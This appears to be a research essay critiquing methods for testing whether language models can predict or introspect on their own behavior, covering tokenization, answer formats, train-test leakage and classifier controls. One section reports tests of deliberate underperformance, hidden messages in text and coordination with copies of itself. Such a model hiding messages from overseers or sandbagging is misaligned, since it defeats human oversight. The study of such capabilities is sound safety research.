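Questions about letters pose an extra difficulty because language models read and write text in tokens rather than letters. Software first splits the text into tokens and replaces each with a number from a fixed list. A common word such as "Lion" may be a single token, so the model receives one number that doesn't show the word's letters. It can learn the spelling only indirectly, for instance from texts that spell words out. This is why some models have miscounted the letters in "strawberry".

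A model can therefore predict its answer correctly and still get the second letter wrong. Suppose it predicts the right word 60% of the time and, when it has the right word, names the second letter correctly 80% of the time. Ignoring lucky guesses, it will score 48%. A model that predicts the right word only 50% of the time but always names its second letter correctly will score 50%, so it will seem better at predicting its own answers.

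A commenter raised this problem in the discussion of *LLMs can learn about themselves by introspection*, and noted that people make mistakes with letters too, since the researchers' own example had wrongly given "o" as the third letter of "Honduras". One of the researchers replied that many of their tasks don't involve letters. That is true, so the problem doesn't undermine the general finding, but it can still affect the scores on letter questions and any average that includes them. It may also explain why GPT-3.5 had difficulty extracting properties from its own answers.

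Researchers can measure the spelling problem separately by giving the model a word and asking for its second letter, again without letting it write out steps. They can also ask about a property that needs no spelling. The commenter suggested asking the model for its three most likely answers and their probabilities, which would test whether it knows what else it might have answered.

### Allowing a neutral answer

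The list of permitted answers can matter as much as the wording of the question. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) tested 24 models with different lists of permitted answers but did not vary the phrasing. They asked which values matter more rather than what the models would do, so their study is related to self-prediction research but not part of it.

Researchers asked each model to compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, two at a time, and ranked the values by how often the model chose each one. They obtained a second ranking from the model's choices in 3,000 moral dilemmas. The score is the rank correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 when the order is identical. In some versions the model had to choose a side, and in others it could also answer "equal preference" or "depends". The researchers left these neutral answers out of the rankings.

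When Llama 3.1 405B had to choose every time, the correlation was about 0.2. When it could give neutral answers about values but still had to choose in the dilemmas, the correlation rose to about 0.7. When models could give neutral answers about both values and dilemmas, many had correlations near zero or negative.

Mahajan and colleagues attribute the rise to neutral answers filtering out weak preferences, so that the ranking reflects the strong ones. This is plausible, but it is the same kind of selection as leaving out refusals. The 0.7 describes how well the model's firm preferences match its choices, and every model gave neutral answers to at least 48.2% of the comparisons, with some giving them to almost all. Sixteen values make 120 pairs, so a model that is neutral on 90% of them leaves only 12, too few to link all 16 values in one ranking.

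The answer format also affects whether more capable models appear to follow their stated values more closely. Among the 16 models with a score on a general capability index, more capable models matched their stated values better when neutral answers were allowed only in the comparisons (correlation 0.58, p = 0.02). The correlation was slightly negative with forced choices in both parts and close to zero with neutral answers allowed in both, but neither result was significant.

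### Choosing and reporting a prompt

A researcher who tries many wordings and reports the best will find some success by luck. With 23 situations and no real relation between answers and behavior, a correlation has a standard error of about 0.21, and the highest correlation from ten independent wordings would average about 0.33. The slang question's correlation of 0.47 could be partly luck for the same reason. Repeating the question on the same 23 situations shows that the model's answers are stable, but not that the wording would work on new situations.

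Researchers can avoid inflating a score by choosing the prompt on one set of data and scoring it on another. Blandfort and Pawar did this with options such as a sentence asking the model to say how it would actually act, "not what you think I might want to hear". On the evaluations used for tuning, the correlation for the forced choice rose from 0.16 in development to 0.22 in the test, and the correlation for prediction from the exact questions stayed at 0.25, so the choice of settings had not inflated either result.

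Testing a single prompt, even a well-chosen one, doesn't show how much the result depends on its wording. A study should also choose several wordings in advance and report the score, compliance rate and share of constant answers for each. If the model has been trained to predict its own behavior, at least one wording should be absent from the training data.

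## Overlap between training and test questions

Leakage occurs when a predictor can get test answers from the training data or the prompt, without knowing anything else about the model. If the test questions closely resemble the training questions, a trained model can score well through leakage alone, and so can an outside predictor with the same records. A high score is therefore stronger evidence of self-knowledge when the test questions differ more from the training questions.

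### How different the test is

Suppose researchers train a model to predict the second character of its answer when it continues a list of countries. They can then test it on questions that differ more and more fundamentally from the training questions.

| What is new in the test | Example |
|---|---|
| The prompt | The second character of its answer to another list of countries |
| The dataset | The second character of its answer to a list of animals |
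| The property | Whether its answer to a list of animals has more than five letters |
| The kind of behavior | Whether it can coordinate with a copy of itself |

Test prompts that are absent from the training data may still closely resemble prompts in it. For example, 12 color names can form only 1,320 ordered lists of three different colors. If a training set contains 1,000 of them, almost every remaining list is a reordering of one in the training set. Binder and colleagues generated up to 3,000 prompts per dataset and put 1,000 of them in the training data, so their tests on datasets used in training may include some such near-copies.

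The main results come from new datasets, but they test properties the models had trained on. Each test dataset also closely resembles one used in training. For example, story sentences resemble Wikipedia sentences, and MMLU resembles ARC. For ethical choices, the models learn to predict whether they would pick the more wealth-seeking or power-seeking option, and are then tested on short-term rewards and survival. This case comes closest to testing a new property because the description of the choice changes, but the model is still predicting whether it would take the more self-interested option.

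Records of a model's behavior should be most useful to another model trying to predict it when the test questions come from datasets used in training. Even then, every model except GPT-3.5 predicted itself better than the other models predicted it, so the similarity between training and test questions was not enough to remove the advantage of self-prediction.

Even when a test question is new, its answer may also have appeared in the training data. Naphade and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 500 ordinary questions, teaching it to produce randomly assigned words as the first or second word of its response. They then asked, "What will my first word likely be?" The model had never trained on this question, but it became better at naming the assigned word. The training data already paired each prompt with that word, so the model could answer by association. They suggest that such associations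 may explain some current introspective abilities.

### Rules that work on new datasets

Keeping a dataset out of training doesn't prevent leakage if a simple rule works on both that dataset and the training data. Suppose a model repeats the last item of a list 30% of the time. Given "France, Japan, Portugal", it often answers "Portugal", and the training record contains "o", the second letter of that answer. After enough such records, a predictor can learn to give the second letter of the list's last item. The same rule gives "o" for "sheep, lion, cow", even though the predictor's training data had no records about animals.

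The rule is right whenever the model repeats the last item. Suppose that in the other 70% of cases, the model's answer happens to share its second letter with the last item 15% of the time. The rule's accuracy is then

$$0.30+0.70\times0.15\approx 0.41$$

If the most common letter accounts for 20% of answers, the rule has a rescaled score of about 0.26. The rule clearly beats the constant guess on a new dataset, but it captures only one pattern in the model's answers, which anyone could notice by reading a few dozen of them.

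On multiple-choice questions, a predictor may not need to know any of the model's habits to score well. One property to predict is whether the model would choose either of two given options out of four, such as B or D. Suppose the model answers 85% of the questions correctly and otherwise picks at random among the wrong options. A predictor that assumes the model is always right will be correct on that 85%. It will also be correct on a third of the rest, because one of the three wrong options is on the same side of the split as the right one. Its accuracy is therefore 90%, compared with about 50% for always guessing the same answer. GPT-4o's accuracy on this property after training was 92.3%, most of which could come from knowing the right answers.

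Binder and colleagues treat successful transfer as evidence of introspection when a model predicts whether its answers will be correct. They argue that a link between features of a question and the model's success is unlikely to hold on a very different set of questions. This is reasonable if the questions are very different, but many such links will hold between lists of countries and lists of animals, or between two sets of exam questions.

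### Whether a second model would learn the same rule

Binder and colleagues reply that GPT-4o should have learned such rules from Llama's records too. At most, this shows that the rules don't explain Llama's lead over GPT-4o. Rules available to both models could still account for much of GPT-4o's 31.8% accuracy in predicting Llama, and for a similar part of Llama's accuracy in predicting itself.

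The reply also depends on GPT-4o learning every useful rule as well as Llama does. But GPT-4o has to infer the last-item rule from single letters, whereas Llama already has the habit and can use the two-step method without learning the rule. Llama would then have a real advantage, but only in information that a person could state in one sentence.

Testing in both directions doesn't solve this problem, because each model benefits from its own habits when it is the target. The researchers could check this directly by counting how often each target repeats the last item and scoring that rule on the test questions. They could also tell GPT-4o about the habit in the prompt and see how much of Llama's lead disappears.

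Blandfort and Pawar consider their own baseline, the average measured behavior of other models, a stronger control than a second model trained on a limited number of records. Their baseline has one clear advantage, which is that an average needs no training and so can't fail to learn a pattern. But it reflects only behavior that models share. If only Llama repeated the last item, the average would miss that habit, and Llama's correct predictions would look like self-knowledge. A second model trained on Llama's records could learn the habit.

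### A simple classifier as a control

The study by Binder and colleagues lacks a control that would measure such rules directly, namely a simple text classifier trained on the same records:

1. Turn each training question into a list of features, such as the property it asks about, the letters of the last item, the length of the prompt and the order of the options.
2. Fit a standard statistical model, such as logistic regression, which gives each feature a weight and adds up the weights to predict the recorded answer.
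3. Test it on the same held-out datasets as the language models.

The classifier has no behavior of its own that could be confused with the target's, and it never refuses. If it scored as well as the self-trained model, researchers would have no reason to credit that model with self-knowledge. A low score would be harder to interpret, because the classifier's features might miss a useful rule, or the rule might depend on understanding the text. A second language model is better at finding such rules, so a study should run both controls and compare the target's self-predictions with whichever control scores higher.

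*Can LLMs Introspect?* includes a close equivalent for a different task that Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues (2026) introduced. A model reads a prompt that contradicts a fact it learned in training, such as one with evidence that the capital of France is Rome. The researchers use the model's activations to measure how strongly it represents the true answer and the false one, and sort the values of each measure into three groups. After seeing 30 labeled examples, the model predicts the group for new cases.

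The classifier received only the model's input embeddings for two names from each case, such as "France" and "Rome". It didn't receive the rest of the prompt or the later activations that determined the labels.

| Target and measure | Model's own accuracy | Classifier's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, true answer | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3 70B, false answer | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Gemma 3 27B, true answer | 0.48 | 0.57 |
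| Gemma 3 27B, false answer | 0.42 | 0.50 |

The classifier did at least as well as the models in all four cases. It probably relied on something like how common the names are, which affects both how well a model remembers a fact and how easily a prompt can override it. This result shows that the models could have reached their scores without monitoring their own activations. It doesn't prove that they used the same cue as the classifier, which learned from up to 450 examples, while each model saw only 30.

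In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) used logistic regression on a task closer to self-prediction. They asked 20 models whether they could answer questions from six benchmarks and trained a classifier on surface features of the reasoning the models wrote before saying yes or no. On three of the benchmarks, the classifier predicted success better than the median model's own judgment. But the classifier used text that the target model wrote, so its accuracy doesn't show how well an outsider could predict success from the question alone. Neither study used records like Llama's second letters, and how well a classifier would do on those is unknown.

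Researchers can also try to make such rules useless during training. In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026), models learn to report a simple signal inside their own network. Ordinary fine-tuning led to "causal bypass", which seems to mean that a model gives correct reports without relying on the signal. Intervening during training corrected this. The general approach makes sense because no rule about the text can predict a change in the signal when the text stays the same.

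### How far self-prediction training carries over

Binder and colleagues also tested their trained models on the Situational Awareness Dataset, Laine and colleagues' collection of tasks measuring a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances. One of these tasks is Predict Tokens, which, as mentioned earlier, closely resembles self-prediction. The control is the copy of GPT-4o that learned from worked examples.

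| Version of GPT-4o | Predict Tokens | Whole dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.26 | 0.47 |
| Control | 0.26 | 0.49 |
| Trained on self-prediction | 0.41 | 0.48 |

Self-prediction training raised the score on Predict Tokens by 15 points, but it raised the score on the whole dataset, which includes Predict Tokens, by only one point, less than the control gained. If the overall score were an equal average of 15 tasks, the gain on Predict Tokens would account for the whole increase, and the other 14 tasks would show no improvement on average.

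Adding a prompt that reminds the model of its situation raised overall scores by three to five points, more than either kind of training did. With this prompt, the control and the self-trained model both scored 0.53.

The researchers then tried three tasks involving new kinds of behavior. GPT-4o's score on a test of coordinating with copies of itself rose from −0.05 to 0, which is still low. Its ability to underperform on purpose didn't improve. On a test of hiding messages in text, it did one point better than the control, a gain the researchers dismiss because two fine-tuning runs can easily differ by that much. The training taught GPT-4o to predict features of short outputs, and there is little sign that it taught anything broader. Blandfort and Pawar found similarly narrow gains in their later training experiments.

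### Planted hints and general questions

*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) studied whether a model's written reasoning helps an outsider predict its other answers. The model answers a question, and a second model, the simulator, reads its reasoning and predicts its answer to a changed version of the question. The training rewards reasoning that leads the simulator to the right prediction. This is not self-prediction, because the simulator makes the prediction, but the results show how much a gain from training can depend on the type of question.

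In one setting, Hase and Potts add a hint to the question, such as a professor's opinion, and the changed version removes it. In the other, a language model writes a related question, for example one that asks for the least likely option instead of the most likely. Their main result is a gain of 35 points with hints and 2 points with related questions. Karvonen and colleagues cite this difference as evidence that good results with hints may overstate general performance.

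The two numbers use different scales. For hints, the score is the geometric mean of the share of influenced answers that the simulator detects and the share of uninfluenced answers that it clears. For related questions, the score is ordinary accuracy. Suppose hints influence 20% of answers, and the simulator clears every uninfluenced answer but detects only 25% of the influenced ones. If training raises detection to 81%, the geometric mean rises 40 points, from 50% to 90%, while accuracy rises only 11 points, from 85% to 96%.

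Hase and Potts also made the related questions harder by keeping only those on which the model and the simulator disagreed about the correct answer. Even so, the general setting looks weak. On two of its four main datasets, a simulator that saw only the model's original answer also improved, so the gain came from more predictable answers rather than better explanations. On MMLU, there was no gain.

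Results within the hint setting depended on what the test changed.

| Test | Model | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| New datasets | gpt-oss-20b | Up 28 to 47 points |
| New hints in favor of an answer | Qwen3-235B | 35% to 70% |
| Hints against an answer | Qwen3-235B | 53% to 57% |

A hint against an answer might be a fake code comment marking an option as incorrect. Hase and Potts suspect that models have trouble with negation. The training may instead have mostly taught the model to admit when it follows a suggestion, which doesn't help when the hint made it reject an option.

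They trained separately for hints and for related questions and report no transfer between the two. The 2-point gain therefore comes from training on related questions, and doesn't measure how much of the 35 points carries over when a model trained on hints is tested on general questions. Karvonen and colleagues did find that training on many kinds of prompt edit transferred to hints, so varied training data may help.

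### Answers visible in the prompt

A prompt can include the target model's earlier answer, which may reveal much of what the predictor needs. This happens in two of the tests by Binder and colleagues, the same two in which models had no advantage in predicting themselves. In the "Are you sure?" test, the predictor is given the original question and the target's answer, then predicts whether the target will change that answer. In the test with planted opinions, the predictor is given the opinion and the target's answer to the prompt containing it. The prompts in the main tests never include the target's answer.

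An outsider that sees a model's answer can check whether it is right and use that to predict whether the model will change it when challenged. Suppose Llama gets half the questions wrong and, when challenged, abandons 75% of its wrong answers and 25% of its right ones. It then changes half of its answers, so always making the same prediction scores 50%. A predictor that knows the right answers and expects Llama to abandon only the wrong ones scores 75%, about what Llama and GPT-4o scored. Llama's real rates may be different, but the example shows how both models could do well without privileged access.

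The same reasoning could explain the result for planted opinions. When Llama's answer matches the professor's opinion, the opinion is more likely to have caused the answer if the answer is wrong. GPT-4o can judge this as easily as Llama can.

The remedy is to show the outsider the same text. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* did this for reports of sampling temperature, using sentences that models had written at low settings (up to 0.5) or high ones (at least 1.5). It compared judgments from three sources:

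- the model that wrote the sentence, reporting on its own temperature
- the same model, judging the sentence as an outside observer would
- a different model, judging the same sentence

If the first source did better than the second, writing might have given the model extra information. If the second did better than the third, the likely reason would be the model's familiarity with its own style. The other models did just as well.

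A model can also work out the answer while it responds. Moran and Whiting found that models' confidence on math problems seemed to reflect their own ability, but this effect came entirely from comparing models trained to reason with models that were not. When asked whether they could solve a problem, the reasoning models tried to solve it first. The test therefore measured their ability to solve the problem rather than to predict the result without solving it. Binder and colleagues avoided this by not allowing chain of thought.

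### Public descriptions of models and benchmarks

The original training data can also leak answers. Binder and colleagues give the example of a model that says it is bad at multiplying three-digit numbers. If its training data contained many corrections of its multiplication, another model could draw the same conclusion from that data, so the statement would not be introspective. The statement might be introspective if the training data contained no such corrections.

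Internet text includes many discussions of what language models do well and badly. A new model can learn from these that models often miscount letters or give in to users, and then correctly report the same about itself. It may also have seen the test questions in training, since MMLU and ARC are public benchmarks and Binder and colleagues published their datasets online. It could also have seen published answers from older models, which would help it predict itself to the extent that it behaves like them.

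Public records can favor the outsider, too. A model's original training data can't directly describe its behavior, because the model didn't exist yet, but the training data of a model built a year later may include descriptions of it. If the newer model predicts the older one as well as the older one predicts itself, the tie may be partly due to those descriptions. This kind of knowledge seems limited so far, at least for behavior rates, since a model's name alone didn't help Blandfort and Pawar's outside analyst.

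Researchers can avoid this leakage by training a model to behave in a way that no earlier text describes. According to *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Plunkett and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to make choices using randomly generated weights for different features, and the models could then report those weights accurately. No earlier text could have contained the weights, but anyone with enough of the choices in the training data could estimate them by regression. To test whether a fine-tuned model has an advantage, researchers would need to give the same choices to a second model or a simple regression and compare its estimates with the fine-tuned model's own report.
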